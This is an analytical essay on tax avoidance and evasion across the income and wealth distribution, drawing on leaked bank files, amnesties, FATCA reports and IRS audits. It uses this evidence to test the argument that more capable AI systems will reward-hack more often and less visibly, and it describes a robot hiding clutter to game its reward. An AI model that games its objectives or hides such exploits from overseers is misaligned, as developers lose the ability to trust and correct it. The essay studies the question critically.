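# Tax avoidance across the income and wealth distribution, and what it suggests about more capable AI

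## What avoidance and evasion are, and the argument under examination

Tax avoidance means lowering a tax bill in ways the law permits or arguably permits. Tax evasion means failing to pay tax that the law requires. Economists study how both vary with income and wealth, partly because tax authorities need to know whom to audit, and partly because inequality statistics come largely from tax returns and are inaccurate if one group hides more than another. The main measurements of evasion differ for people at the very top.

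The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), audits randomly chosen taxpayers to estimate non-compliance in the whole population. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, pooled these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people across most of the income distribution had left 4 to 5 percent of their true income off their returns, compared with 0.6 percent for the top 0.01 percent by income. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019), in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, worked chiefly from leaked customer files from HSBC's Swiss private bank, which they matched to tax records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. They estimated that the richest 0.01 percent of Scandinavian households evade about 25 percent of the tax they owe, far more than any group below them.

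These two figures measure slightly different things. The American figure is a share of income, with people ranked by income, while the Scandinavian figure is a share of taxes, with households ranked by wealth. The 25 percent also depends on a separate estimate of how much money is held in tax havens. These differences affect the size of the gap, but they don't obviously explain why one curve falls at the top while the other rises.

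The rise in tax avoidance with income and wealth suggests an argument about artificial intelligence. If the people with the most resources find the most ways around tax rules, then perhaps AI systems, as they become more capable, will find more ways around their developers' objectives and leave fewer traces. How strongly the tax evidence supports that prediction depends on what counts as avoidance, how researchers measure it, and why it rises where it does.

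### Avoidance, evasion and the grey area

Tax authorities tend to define avoidance by its conflict with what lawmakers intended. In the UK, HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) describes it as bending the rules to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended, "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". The Canada Revenue Agency's *Tax Gap in Canada* uses nearly the same test and separates avoidance from ordinary tax planning, which uses credits and deductions for their intended purpose. Evasion, in the Canadian account, typically means deliberately ignoring a specific part of the law, for instance by under-reporting receipts or overstating expenses, and it can lead to criminal prosecution. Economists usually define avoidance more broadly. Gleckman and Rosenthal's *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders* explains that they include any lawful reduction in tax, however aggressive and whatever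 the taxpayer's intent.

One example of avoidance is micro-captive insurance, in which a business owner sets up a small insurance company in a place like Bermuda and pays it to insure the business. The premium is a business expense, so it lowers the owner's taxable profit in the United States. The owner's insurer pays no income tax on the premium because Bermuda has no income tax. This is avoidance if the company meets the legal criteria for providing insurance, but Guyton and colleagues class the same payments as evasion if the insurance is a pretence.

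Undeclared foreign bank accounts are a simpler case. Owning a Swiss bank account is legal, as Alstadsæter and colleagues point out, so long as the owner declares the interest, dividends and capital gains at home. An owner who leaves them off the tax return has evaded tax, whether or not anyone prosecutes.

Many arrangements fall between these cases, and some extreme examples use a US deduction for protecting land. Congress lets owners who agree to preserve their land deduct the value of the rights they give up. The agreement is called a conservation easement. In the syndicated version, investors buy into a partnership that owns land, the partnership donates the development rights, and the investors share the deduction, whose size depends on what the rights were worth. One partnership, North Donald LA Property, gave up the rights on about 260 acres in Louisiana and claimed $115,391,000. In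 February 2026 the US Tax Court allowed $175,824. The tax lawyer Jack Townsend (2026) quotes the court's calculation in *Tax Court (Lauber) Rejects Bullshit Syndicated Conservation Easement (BSSCE) Valuation Claim (2/19/26)*. The land was worth $2,975 an acre before the donation, about what the buyers had paid for it in 2016, and $2,300 an acre afterwards. The donation therefore cost the owners $675 an acre, and the partnership had claimed more than 650 times the total.

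Almost all of the deduction that the partnership passed on to its investors was unwarranted, and the court imposed a 40 percent penalty for grossly misstating the value. But it refused the 75 percent penalty for civil fraud because the IRS had not shown, by clear and convincing evidence, an intent to evade tax. The National Law Review's *A Win on Fraud, a Warning on Valuation* (2026) attributes that refusal largely to disclosure, since the partnership had reported the transaction openly on its return, including that it was of a type the IRS had flagged. In 2023, a jury convicted two promoters over another scheme of this type, which involved backdated documents and false filings. They received prison sentences of 25 and 23 years, according to the IRS's *Conservation easements*, and their appeals are pending. The same type of scheme can therefore lead to a disallowed deduction or to prison,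 depending on what the participants concealed.

Tax advisers routinely work in this grey area. Gleckman and Rosenthal describe how advisers write opinions on the odds that a deduction will survive a challenge, for example that it is "more likely than not" to do so. Advisers are not allowed to factor in the chance that the IRS will never examine the deduction, but some of their clients do.

Researchers have to classify each case as avoidance or evasion, and their conventions affect what a published rate of evasion means. Guyton and colleagues follow the auditor's recommendation, before any dispute or appeal, and count honest mistakes along with deliberate cheating, as audit studies usually do. Alstadsæter and colleagues check whether the owner reported the account and its income on a tax return. They do not require a conviction, because a leaked file is generally too weak to prove a case in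 court and prosecutors concentrate on the largest cases. HMRC uses narrower categories, with separate ones for error, failure to take reasonable care and "legal interpretation". An audit study's rate of evasion can therefore include a good deal that HMRC would classify differently, and much that no court would call fraud.

### Ranking households and counting what they hide

Income is what a household receives in a year, and wealth is what it owns minus what it owes. A surgeon with a high salary and a large mortgage may therefore rank near the top by income but in the middle by wealth. The reverse may be true of the founder of a company that pays no dividends. In the Scandinavian study, the top 0.01 percent are the households with more than $44.5 million in net wealth at the end of 2006.

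Ranking evaders by income is hard because evasion changes the reported incomes used to rank them. Suppose someone earns $10 million and reports $300,000. A researcher who sorts people by reported income will place this person among well-paid professionals and count the missing $9.7 million towards that group's evasion. The people left at the top are there because they declared high incomes, so this way of sorting almost guarantees that the top group looks honest.

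Guyton and colleagues therefore rank taxpayers by an estimate of true income, which for audited returns is the reported income plus whatever the auditor found. This corrects the ranking only to the extent that the auditor finds the hidden income, so someone whose $9.7 million stays hidden will still be ranked among the professionals. For people who came forward about offshore accounts, the same study uses income from the year after the disclosure, when they had probably begun to report in full. Alstadsæter and colleagues address the same problem by adding the money hidden at HSBC to each household's visible wealth before ranking the households.

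A group's total evasion has two components. Participation is whether a household evades at all, and amount is the share of its wealth or income that it hides if it does. (Economists call these the extensive and the intensive margin.) If 10 percent of the households in a group evade, each of them hides 40 percent of its wealth, and all the households are equally rich, then the group as a whole hides

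$$0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.04,$$

or 4 percent of its wealth. A group with twice the participation and the same amount would hide 8 percent, and so would a group with the same participation and twice the amount, but the two results would call for different explanations. If hiding money has an entry price, such as a minimum fee, one would expect mainly participation to rise with wealth. If richer people are simply better at hiding money, it would be odd for the amount not to rise as well. Leaks also show participation more reliably in shape than in level. The HSBC files cover one bank, so the fraction of households that appear in them is far below the fraction that evade anywhere, though the way the fraction changes from one wealth group to the next can still be informative.

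How much income a household can hide depends heavily on third-party reporting, in which employers, banks and others send the tax authority information on people's income. The authority compares these reports with tax returns, so it can detect an omitted salary without sending an auditor. Reporting is most thorough for wages and pensions, followed by interest and dividends from domestic banks. It covers little or none of the income from a one-person business. For wages, employers in the United States also withhold tax before paying workers.

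Third-party reporting covers income at the top only partially. Many rich Americans earn their money through pass-through businesses, which are partnerships and S corporations (a type of closely held company) whose profits appear on the owners' own tax returns. The business sends each owner and the IRS a form stating the owner's share of the profit. This form looks like a third-party report, but a sole owner who controls the business decides what it contains. The IRS received no third-party reports on foreign accounts until 2014. The bottom 99 percent of Americans get most of their income from wages and pensions, but within the top 1 percent income shifts towards private businesses and capital gains, so the opportunity to evade changes with income.

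### Reward hacking

Developers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical score, called a reward, and adjusting them towards behaviour that raises it. The score is usually an imperfect measure of what the developers want. A system is reward hacking when it scores well in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter. Its designers want everything put where it belongs, but the robot can earn the same reward by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. This satisfies the wording of the task but defeats its purpose. HMRC describes tax avoidance in very similar terms, which is why the tax record looks relevant to AI.

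### The argument in three premises

The prediction at issue is that more capable AI systems will exploit flaws in their objectives more often and less visibly. The argument from taxes to that prediction needs three premises, and each can have a short name:

1. The gradient premise: avoidance and evasion rise steeply at the top of the income and wealth distribution. (A gradient is the change in either one as one moves up the ranking.)
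2. The skill premise: they rise because richer actors are better at finding exploits.
3. The transfer premise: AI capability resembles that skill closely enough for the pattern to carry over.

The argument depends on all of them, but its prediction could be right even if the tax record were irrelevant to it. Evidence for the prediction would then have to come from AI systems themselves.

The gradient premise has to be checked against data. Evidence on evasion comes from leaked bank files, tax amnesties, random audits, and audits of people whom tax authorities already suspect. Lawful avoidance leaves no missing income for an auditor to find, so researchers look for it in effective tax rates, which divide all the taxes a household pays by some measure of its income. The gradient for evasion may differ from the gradient for avoidance. Visibility also matters, because audits may find little evasion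 at the top either because that group complies or because it hides its income well. Audits alone can't show which explanation is right, but one way to find out is to identify evaders from another source and check whether auditors had caught them.

The skill premise is harder to test, because rich people differ from everyone else in several ways at once. They have more tax at stake, so the same trick saves them more. They can spread a fixed fee over a larger saving, and more of their income escapes third-party reporting. The argument depends on exploit-finding skill in a strict sense, meaning the ability to discover a way to satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, with stakes and opportunity held equal. Testing this requires comparisons that hold at least some of the other differences fixed, such as between taxpayers with similar incomes but different knowledge or measured ability,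 or between the same taxpayers before and after they change advisers. Bought advice complicates these comparisons. When an investor buys a share in an easement partnership, a promoter found the exploit and sold it, so the purchase doesn't show that the investor has this skill.

The tax data can suggest what pattern to look for, but testing the transfer premise requires evidence from AI research. The most direct evidence would compare more and less capable systems on the same tasks, after the same training, and count how often each one hacks its reward and how often its overseers notice. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a suitable kind of measurement, comparing an agent's visible reward with its performance on a safety objective that the agent is not shown. Clean comparisons between capability levels are harder to find. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language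 model testing, warns that reported rates of reward hacking depend on the task and the software around the model, and do not separate the effect of scale from that of training, prompting or architecture. The skill premise has the same problem, because wealthier people also have higher stakes, better opportunities and paid advisers.

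## Leaked bank records, amnesties and offshore account reports

For a long time economists could estimate how much money was held in tax havens, but they didn't know who owned it. That changed when insiders leaked customer files from offshore firms, and when governments offered milder penalties to evaders who came forward. Both sources contain names, so a researcher with access to tax records can look up how rich each person is. Alstadsæter and colleagues did this for Norway, Sweden and Denmark, and the 25 percent figure comes from their work.

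### The Scandinavian samples

In 2007 Hervé Falciani, a systems engineer at HSBC's Swiss private bank, extracted the internal records of all 30,412 clients. He gave them to the French government, which shared them with other countries. The Scandinavian tax authorities picked out every account with a possible Scandinavian connection and linked about 90 percent of these to someone's tax return. They could often do this even when a shell company (one that exists mainly on paper, to hold assets) owned the account, because anti-money-laundering rules required the bank to record the person behind it.

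Falciani took the whole client list, so it includes clients whom no tax inspector suspected and who never confessed. The bank also seems to have been fairly ordinary. It managed 4.4 percent of the foreign wealth in Swiss banks, and Scandinavians owned about 1 percent of the money it managed, the same as their share of foreign money in Swiss banks overall. Alstadsæter and colleagues found no sign that it courted richer clients than its competitors did. It advertised in most of the world's airports, so its clients may have been somewhat less rich than its competitors' clients. Danish and Norwegian investigators found that 90 to 95 percent of the account holders had evaded tax by not reporting the income.

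The researchers dropped people who claimed to live abroad, counted each household once, and removed the Norwegians who had declared their accounts. This left 520 households. The sample still includes perhaps 20 to 30 properly declared Danish and Swedish accounts that the researchers had no way to remove.

Their second sample comes from the Panama Papers, the leaked files of Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up shell companies. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the owners' names in 2016, and the researchers matched 165 of these owners to wealth records in Norway and Sweden. This sample is weaker evidence because shell companies have legal uses, and nobody has established how many of the 165 evaded tax. Also, where one shell company belonged to another, the real owner usually stayed hidden.

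Tax amnesties supplied a much larger group of 8,233 households, 1,422 Norwegian and 6,811 Swedish. These people certainly evaded tax, since they admitted it, but they also chose to come forward. Hardly anyone did so before 2009, when the G20 countries pressed tax havens to hand over bank information on request. In Norway, people who volunteer their hidden assets pay no penalty (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Le Guern Herry, 2022).

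To rank these households by wealth, the researchers needed to know what everyone else owned. Scandinavian data are unusually good for this because banks, funds and insurers report the year-end value of their clients' assets to the authorities, and land registries cover property. The researchers raised housing values to market prices and estimated pension wealth and the value of unlisted companies, which the registers record poorly or not at all. When they repeated key results without these adjustments, the differences were negligible.

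### Who hides money, and how much of it

The table gives the main results of Alstadsæter and colleagues in percent. The dollar ranges are net wealth in 2006 for the three countries together. The Panama Papers and amnesty columns leave out Denmark, so their wealth thresholds are slightly lower. The last column covers only Norway because the Swedish records don't show amounts.

| Wealth group | Had an HSBC account | Share of wealth hidden at HSBC | In the Panama Papers | Used an amnesty | Share of wealth disclosed in amnesty |
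|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P90–95 ($0.6–0.9m) | 0.01 | 38 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 |
| P95–99 ($0.9–2.0m) | 0.03 | 39 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 27 |
| P99–99.5 ($2.0–3.0m) | 0.07 | 42 | 0.04 | 2.83 | 31 |
| P99.5–99.9 ($3.0–9.1m) | 0.19 | 47 | 0.04 | 4.31 | 31 |
| P99.9–99.95 ($9.1–14.6m) | 0.38 | 36 | 0.16 | 8.16 | 31 |
| P99.95–99.99 ($14.6–44.5m) | 0.66 | 37 | 0.17 | 11.49 | 33 |
| Top 0.01% (over $44.5m) | 0.94 | 39 | 1.19 | 13.77 | 26 |

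Participation rises with wealth in all three samples, though how steeply it rises varies. The richest 0.01 percent were about 13 times as likely to have an undeclared HSBC account as households in the lower half of the top 1 percent (0.94 against 0.07 percent). Both percentages are low because they cover only one bank, which held about 2 percent of the world's offshore wealth. The same ratio is about 5 in the amnesties and about 30 in the Panama Papers.

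Rich Scandinavians were far more likely than moderately rich ones to hide money abroad, but among those who did, the fraction of wealth hidden did not rise with wealth. HSBC clients kept around 40 percent of their wealth at the bank whether they had $2 million or $50 million. Amnesty users had hidden a little under a third of theirs, again with no trend by wealth.

This fits poorly with the skill premise, under which the amount should rise as well. A flat amount fits better with a barrier to entry, and the researchers favour an explanation of this sort, in which banks choose rich clients. But the evidence for a flat amount is limited in two ways. The estimates for the richest groups have standard errors of about 9 percentage points, so they could miss a moderate rise or fall. The HSBC files also give account values for only 300 of the 520 households, mainly because clients had moved accounts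 into shell companies. The amount is therefore missing for many of the clients with more elaborate arrangements, who matter most for a claim about skill.

The top group is also very small. The three countries had about 10.6 million households, so the top 0.01 percent contains roughly 1,060, and 0.94 percent of those is ten households. With so few, the researchers couldn't reject the possibility that the top 0.01 percent used HSBC no more than the rest of the top 0.1 percent did. When they split the top 0.1 percent into halves, the richer half was more likely to have an account, but only at the 10 percent significance level. The Panama Papers figure of 1.19 percent amounts to about nine households.

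Pooling amnesty users with HSBC clients in Norway and Sweden shows that about 110 households, or 14.8 percent of the top 0.01 percent, had hidden money, compared with 11.8 percent of the group just below. The difference is statistically significant. The rise in the share hiding money from the bottom of the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent is well established, but the evidence for a further rise within the top 0.1 percent comes mostly from people who volunteered the information.

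### Do amnesties attract a particular kind of evader?

Amnesty data could mislead if rich and less rich evaders differ in their willingness to confess. In theory, the bias could go either way. Very rich evaders may stay quiet because they have confidence in their trusts and shell companies, or they may confess because they expect governments to pursue them first. Less wealthy evaders may not have the cash to pay the back taxes.

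Alstadsæter and colleagues tested this by comparing the amnesty users with the HSBC clients, whose exposure did not depend on their own choices. The HSBC clients could have used the amnesties too, since the Scandinavian authorities did not receive the list until 2015. The odds of appearing in an amnesty were 32.8 times the odds of appearing in the HSBC files for people between the 95th and 99.5th percentiles of wealth, and 20.4 times for the top 0.1 percent. Richer evaders were therefore somewhat less likely to come forward.

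The researchers consider this bias small, and for their purposes it probably is. They use the samples to estimate each wealth group's share of hidden money. The top 0.01 percent owned 55 percent of it in the HSBC files and 48 percent in the amnesties, a difference well within the statistical noise. But an evader whose bank never knew the account's real owner, and who also ignored the amnesty, appears in neither sample. If such people are mostly very rich, both samples understate how steeply evasion rises with wealth.

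### From account lists to 25 percent of taxes owed

To estimate how much tax a whole group evades, Alstadsæter and colleagues went through five steps:

1. They estimated that Scandinavians held $51 billion in tax havens in 2007, or 1.6 percent of household wealth. This is the Scandinavian part of a world total of $5.6 trillion, which Zucman had earlier derived from international financial statistics. Havens' own figures on the nationality of their depositors determine each country's part.
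2. They assumed that 90 percent of this money was undeclared, in line with what investigators found at HSBC.
3. They assumed that wealth groups own the hidden money in the same proportions as in the HSBC and amnesty samples, which gives the top 0.01 percent an average of 51.6 percent.
4. They assumed that it earned a taxable return of 4.5 percent a year.
5. They applied each group's marginal tax rate on income from capital. For the top 0.01 percent this was 49 percent, with wealth taxes included.

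In billions of dollars, the tax that the top group evades each year comes to

$$51 \times 0.90 \times 0.516 \times 0.045 \times 0.49 \approx 0.52,$$

or about half a million dollars per household. If this is 25 percent of what the group owed, it owed about $2.1 billion and paid about $1.6 billion.

The same figures imply that the top group hid about $24 billion. Its recorded wealth was 4 to 5 percent of the Scandinavian total, or about $130 to $160 billion, so it hid roughly 15 percent of its wealth. (A shortcut in the study, which scales up from HSBC alone, gives 20 percent.) For 15 percent of wealth to account for 25 percent of taxes, the tax owed on a hidden dollar must be about twice that on a recorded one. This is plausible because about half of the visible wealth of the top 1 percent consists of shares in closely held companies, whose owners can postpone tax by leaving profits in the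 company. Hidden investments escape tax without this arrangement. Some of the 25 percent therefore comes from lawful avoidance on visible wealth, which shrinks the tax bill against which the researchers measure evasion.

Evasion also rises more steeply with wealth because income at the top comes mostly from wealth. Someone in the top 0.01 percent who hides 40 percent of her wealth hides close to 40 percent of her income. A surgeon who hides 40 percent of her savings still pays tax on her salary, so she evades a much smaller share of her total tax bill. Even if people at every wealth level were equally likely to hide money offshore and hid the same share of their wealth, evasion as a share of taxes owed would rise with wealth. Across the whole population, offshore evasion is only 0.6 percent of taxes.

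The weakest part of the estimate is probably the total in the first step, since nobody observes it directly. Alstadsæter and colleagues checked it by scaling up the Scandinavian money at HSBC according to the bank's share of the world's offshore wealth, and got nearly the same answer. The check isn't fully independent, because it uses the same world total of $5.6 trillion. Other estimates of that total are mostly higher, some several times higher, so the first step may well understate hidden wealth.

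The researchers also tried two extreme cases. In the low case, they assumed that Scandinavians own nothing offshore except what the Swiss central bank directly records. This halves the total, and the top group then evades 12 percent of its taxes. Taken literally, the assumption is too low, since about half of the money in the Norwegian amnesty came from outside Switzerland, but the same estimate would apply if Scandinavians declared about half of their offshore wealth. In the high case, they assumed that Scandinavians keep as large a share of their wealth offshore as the world average, which raises the figure to 40 percent. Under the assumptions the researchers find plausible, it stays between 20 and 30 percent.

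All of these scenarios assume that unidentified people hid a good deal of money. If HSBC's clients used no other offshore bank, the benchmark implies that about half of the top 0.01 percent hid money abroad, while the leak and the amnesties together identify 15 percent. If some evaders had accounts at several banks, the share would be lower than half, but the total hidden would be the same because each of them would be hiding more. Extrapolating from the 15 percent to the total assumes that other banks' customers were much like HSBC's. The amnesties support this assumption, because more than 99 percent of the people who used them had hidden their money outside HSBC, and that money was distributed similarly. Even the low scenario gives an evasion rate well above anything auditors detected among ordinary Danes, so the contrast between the top and everyone else doesn't depend on the exact 25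 percent figure.

### A flatter pattern in the Netherlands

The Dutch evidence is the best reason not to treat the Scandinavian figure as typical of rich countries. *Offshore Tax Evasion and Wealth Inequality* (Leenders, Lejour and colleagues, 2020) draws on records of 27,710 people who used a Dutch tax amnesty between 2002 and 2018. Participation rose strongly with wealth, as in Scandinavia, and exceeded 10 percent in the top 0.01 percent. But the share of their wealth that participants had hidden fell from just under 20 percent in the lower half of the richest tenth to 7.5 percent in the top 0.01 percent. As a result, the top 0.01 percent owned 7 percent of the money that the amnesty uncovered, compared with 48 percent in Scandinavia.

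Differences in measurement don't obviously explain this. The Dutch registers record closely held companies at book value, which may understate their value by half. Correcting for that would raise the visible wealth of the richest households and make their hidden share even smaller.

In the journal version, Leenders and colleagues (2023) estimate that Dutch households at the top evade around 8 percent of the tax they owe. The "merely rich", those in the top 10 percent but outside the top 0.1 percent, own 67 percent of the hidden wealth.

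One explanation is distance. Belgium borders the Netherlands, so a Dutch household of moderate means could open an account there at little cost. Leenders and colleagues found that the bottom 99 percent of households owned more than two thirds of the amnesty money from Belgium, but only 38 percent from Luxembourg and 23 percent from Switzerland. Ease of access explains this pattern directly, whereas it is hard to see why skill at finding loopholes would produce it.

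The very rich may also have had less reason to evade. Most of their wealth is in companies they own, where profits face no personal tax until the company pays them out, and owners can live on loans from the company until then. Others may have moved to low-tax countries before the data begin. Both would make evasion at the top truly lower than in Scandinavia.

The richest Dutch evaders may have used better structures and never come forward. Leenders and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 616 undeclared accounts that the Dutch tax authority obtained by requesting information about customers of four Swiss banks. The owners of these accounts had not come forward, and the top 0.1 percent owned under 7 percent of the hidden wealth, against 31 percent of the amnesty money. But the requests covered only people who held accounts in their own names, which is about the simplest way to hide money,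 so the comparison leaves out anyone who used better structures. The Dutch amount may fall with wealth because rich people hid less, or because the money they hid was harder to find.

Participation in the Dutch amnesty jumped just before penalties went up, especially in 2009 and 2014, when a zero-penalty period was about to end. Who comes forward in an amnesty depends on its terms and on the threat of getting caught, so differences between countries' amnesty data partly reflect differences in enforcement.

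### Colombia, where disclosure came under pressure

Such a threat had a more dramatic effect in Colombia. *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World* (Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, 2021) studied a government programme that let people disclose hidden wealth between 2015 and 2017. It found that two fifths of the wealthiest 0.01 percent had evaded taxes, and that these evaders had concealed a third of their wealth offshore. The share of wealth concealed is close to that in the Norwegian amnesty, but participation was about three times as high as in the Scandinavian amnesties.

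Rich Colombians did not necessarily evade three times as often as rich Scandinavians. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha report that the penalty for disclosing rose from 10 percent in 2015 to 13 percent in 2017, that the Panama Papers appeared in the middle of the programme, and that Colombia then made tax evasion punishable by prison. ICIJ's *How the Panama Papers spooked Colombia's elite to own up* reports that the leak led to a ninefold increase in disclosed wealth. ICTD's *Can wealth taxation work in developing countries*, a summary from a research centre on tax and development, adds that most participants came forward about six months after the criminal law passed, at least partly because of it. Scandinavian evaders never faced such a sequence of shocks, so more of them may have kept their evasion hidden.

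In a more recent study of Colombia, *Behavioural Responses to Wealth Taxation*, Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha (2025) linked tax records from 1993 to 2016 with the Panama Papers and followed taxpayers through four major wealth tax reforms. Taxpayers immediately declared less wealth when they faced the tax, mainly by overstating debts and understating business assets that the authorities couldn't check against other records. The wealthiest also moved assets into hard-to-trace entities in tax havens, and they did this more when tax rates rose, according to Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study, *Taxing wealth*.

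A tax reform immediately changes how much people can gain by hiding wealth, but it doesn't make them more capable. The same class of people used havens more after a tax increase, which shows that higher stakes alone can drive concealment. It is unclear why the wealthiest chose havens while others overstated their debts, but skill, advice or the cost of going offshore could explain it.

### What foreign banks now report to the IRS

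Leaks and amnesties reveal only some offshore accounts. Far more complete data has been available since the United States began to enforce the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 law that requires foreign banks and funds to report accounts controlled by American taxpayers to the IRS. An institution that refuses loses 30 percent of its income from US investments to a withholding tax, so nearly all have an incentive to cooperate.

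Johannesen, Reck and colleagues (2023) analysed these reports in *The Offshore World According to FATCA*. They found about $4 trillion in foreign accounts in 2018, $1.9 trillion of it in tax havens. Partnerships, mostly investment funds, held many of the largest accounts, and the researchers traced these through layers of ownership to the people who ultimately owned them.

More than 60 percent of Americans in the top 0.01 percent by income owned a foreign account, directly or through a partnership. The rate was below 40 percent in the lower half of the top 0.1 percent, below 20 percent in the lower half of the top 1 percent, and below 5 percent in the lower half of the top tenth. These are minimum figures, because the researchers could not link almost 40 percent of the money to an owner's tax return. The top 0.01 percent owned about 30 percent of the foreign assets the researchers could assign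 to individuals.

The top 0.01 percent were just over 10 times as likely to own a reported account as people in the top tenth but outside the top 1 percent. Johannesen and colleagues find this profile broadly similar to those in the earlier studies, but perhaps slightly less steep. Ranking people by income rather than wealth probably flattens it. About 15 percent of the assets belong to people in the bottom half of the income distribution, and more than half of that belongs to people in the bottom tenth. Many of these are wealthy people who made large business losses that year and would rank near the top by wealth.

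The FATCA reports don't measure evasion, however. An American who invests in a hedge fund registered in the Cayman Islands may appear in them and still pay all the tax she owes. Foreign account ownership rises with income mainly because of indirect ownership through partnerships and accounts in havens, which is what one would see if rich people simply invested in more of these funds. The share of people whose only foreign assets are directly held accounts outside tax havens is roughly the same throughout the top 5 percent. So the use of tax havens can rise steeply with income even if evasion does not. This weakens the Panama Papers as evidence, since nobody knows which of those owners evaded tax. It weakens the HSBC sample much less, because investigators had checked the Danish and Norwegian tax returns.

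The bank reports offer a check on two assumptions behind the 25 percent estimate, though for a different country and a later decade. Where the banks reported interest and dividends, haven accounts earned about 5 percent a year from those alone, so the assumed return of 4.5 percent looks reasonable. The $1.9 trillion in havens equals about 10 percent of American GDP, whereas the method that produced the Scandinavian total had put US haven wealth at about 7 percent of GDP in 2007. Either haven wealth grew faster than the economy after 2007 or the older method missed some of it, and neither explanation suggests that the method exaggerates.

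How much tax Americans evaded on this money is still unknown. Johannesen and colleagues illustrate the uncertainty by calculating how much extra tax FATCA might raise each year from owners who kept their haven accounts. If the share of income these owners report rose by 5 percentage points and was taxed at 15 percent, the gain would be at most about $1 billion. If the share rose by 90 points and was taxed at 25 percent, the gain would be $21 to $30 billion. Both calculations use the same accounts, and the researchers do not say which is closer to the truth.

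## What random audits find and what they miss

Random audits avoid the main weakness of leaks and amnesties, which cover only people who chose a particular bank or confessed. But audits measure only the evasion that auditors find. What they find is probably a fair guide to simple evasion by most people, such as undeclared takings, but there is good evidence that it isn't a fair guide for people with very high incomes.

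### What auditors found in Denmark and the United States

Alstadsæter and colleagues compared their offshore estimates with the results of Danish random audits of 18,985 taxpayers. The auditors found that Danes evade 2.2 percent of the taxes they owe, and that no wealth group evades more than 5 percent. The rate is low mainly because third-party reporting leaves most Danes few chances to evade. The self-employed have many more chances, and 44.9 percent of them evade. But self-employment accounts for only 6 percent of Danish output, and the self-employed range from plumbers in the middle of the wealth distribution to lawyers near the top, so their evasion doesn't push any one group's rate very high.

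These audits reveal little about the very rich. A sample of 18,985 people drawn evenly from the population would contain about two members of the top 0.01 percent, and routine audits aren't designed to trace money through foreign banks. Alstadsæter and colleagues therefore use the audits to estimate ordinary evasion and add their own estimate of offshore evasion.

The American audit sample is large enough to show the top 0.01 percent separately. Guyton and colleagues had 105,167 audited returns, including 12,003 from the top 1 percent by reported income, because the IRS over-sampled high earners. The auditors came from the division for small businesses and the self-employed, and they followed its standard procedures. They compared each return with third-party reports and the taxpayer's own records.

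Random audits found that Americans leave 4.0 percent of their income off their returns overall. The rate is 3.6 percent in the lower half of the top 1 percent, 2.2 percent just inside the top 0.1 percent, and 0.6 percent in the top 0.01 percent. People in the top 0.01 percent had an average income of $25.2 million, and auditors found that about $149,000 of it was unreported. The estimates are fairly precise, so sampling noise alone does not explain the decline.

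About half of unreported income belonged to sole proprietors, who run a business without setting up a separate company or partnership. They left out 37 percent of their business income, while wage earners left out 0.2 percent of their wages.

The under-reporting rate falls at the top, which is odd given where the income there comes from. The IRS estimates that people under-report 17 percent of income that has only partial third-party reporting, such as pass-through profits and capital gains, compared with 1 percent of wages. Profits and gains matter most at the top, so one would expect the rate to rise there.

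Guyton and colleagues found direct evidence that random audits missed evasion among the highest-income taxpayers. The IRS also audits people it has reason to suspect, and between 2007 and 2013 it audited an average of 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent by reported income each year. The auditors recommended $967 million a year in additional tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid all the tax they owed, the group would have evaded 1.2 percent of its taxes. The estimate from random audits was below 0.05 percent.

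The gap between those two numbers may not be statistically significant, since random samples of such a small group vary a lot. But the IRS is very unlikely to have chosen every evader for a targeted audit. If it found half of the group's evasion, for instance, random audits that missed nothing should have produced an estimate twice as high as the targeted-audit figure. The actual estimate was far lower, and it is precise enough that chance is a very unlikely explanation. Taxpayers in the top 0.01 percent also dispute more than half of the additional tax that auditors recommend, so some of the $967 million may not have been owed. But both figures use the auditors' initial recommendations, and removing all the disputed tax from the $967 million would still leave several times the random-audit estimate.

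### Offshore accounts that auditors had missed

In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on offshore evasion. It forced some foreign banks to hand over records on American clients, and in 2009 the IRS opened a programme in which people could disclose hidden accounts, pay penalties and avoid prosecution. Guyton and colleagues compiled two lists of likely evaders from this period. The first contains 50,020 participants in the disclosure programme. The second contains 31,752 people with US addresses who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011. Since the 1970s, anyone with more than $10,000 abroad has had to file a form reporting it. Some people on the second list may not have known this, but earlier research had found that most such people were evading tax.

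The IRS had already audited some of them at random. Auditors had examined the foreign-account reporting of 98 programme participants before those participants came forward, and had flagged fewer than five of them. The second list included 41 people whom the IRS had audited after it began checking for foreign accounts, and again auditors had flagged fewer than five. The result was the same for a broader group of 187 people who had a random audit before first reporting a foreign account, whether in a haven or elsewhere.

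These comparisons are biased against the auditors, because anyone they caught would have had to start reporting the account and so would not appear on a later list of new disclosures. The researchers therefore also looked at everyone in the random sample. The share auditors caught with an undeclared account was far below the share who later disclosed one. Nearly 7 percent of the top 0.01 percent by income appear on at least one of the two lists, which include only people who came forward.

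The auditors could have missed even an account in the owner's own name, because the IRS had no reports from foreign banks to check against, and before tax year 2009 random audits did not specifically check whether people had reported foreign accounts. Some evaders used more elaborate arrangements. In 178 cases that the Justice Department publicised between 2009 and 2021, at least 78 percent of the owners had used a shell company, trust or similar structure, and at least 35 percent had used several connected ones. But prosecutors choose the most serious cases, so these figures probably overstate how elaborate the typical arrangement was.

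People on the second list disclosed $124 billion. The top 0.01 percent by income owned 21 percent of it, and the rest of the top 0.1 percent owned 29 percent. This wealth is less concentrated than the hidden money in Scandinavia, but much more concentrated than visible American wealth. The top 0.01 percent own about 7 percent of that visible wealth. As with the amnesties, the richest evaders may have been less likely to come forward, in which case the true concentration is higher.

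### Profits that auditors did not check

Besides offshore accounts, the random audits missed income from pass-through businesses, which probably matter more, at least in the United States. These businesses provide almost half of the reported income of the highest earners, but less than 5 percent for the bottom 90 percent.

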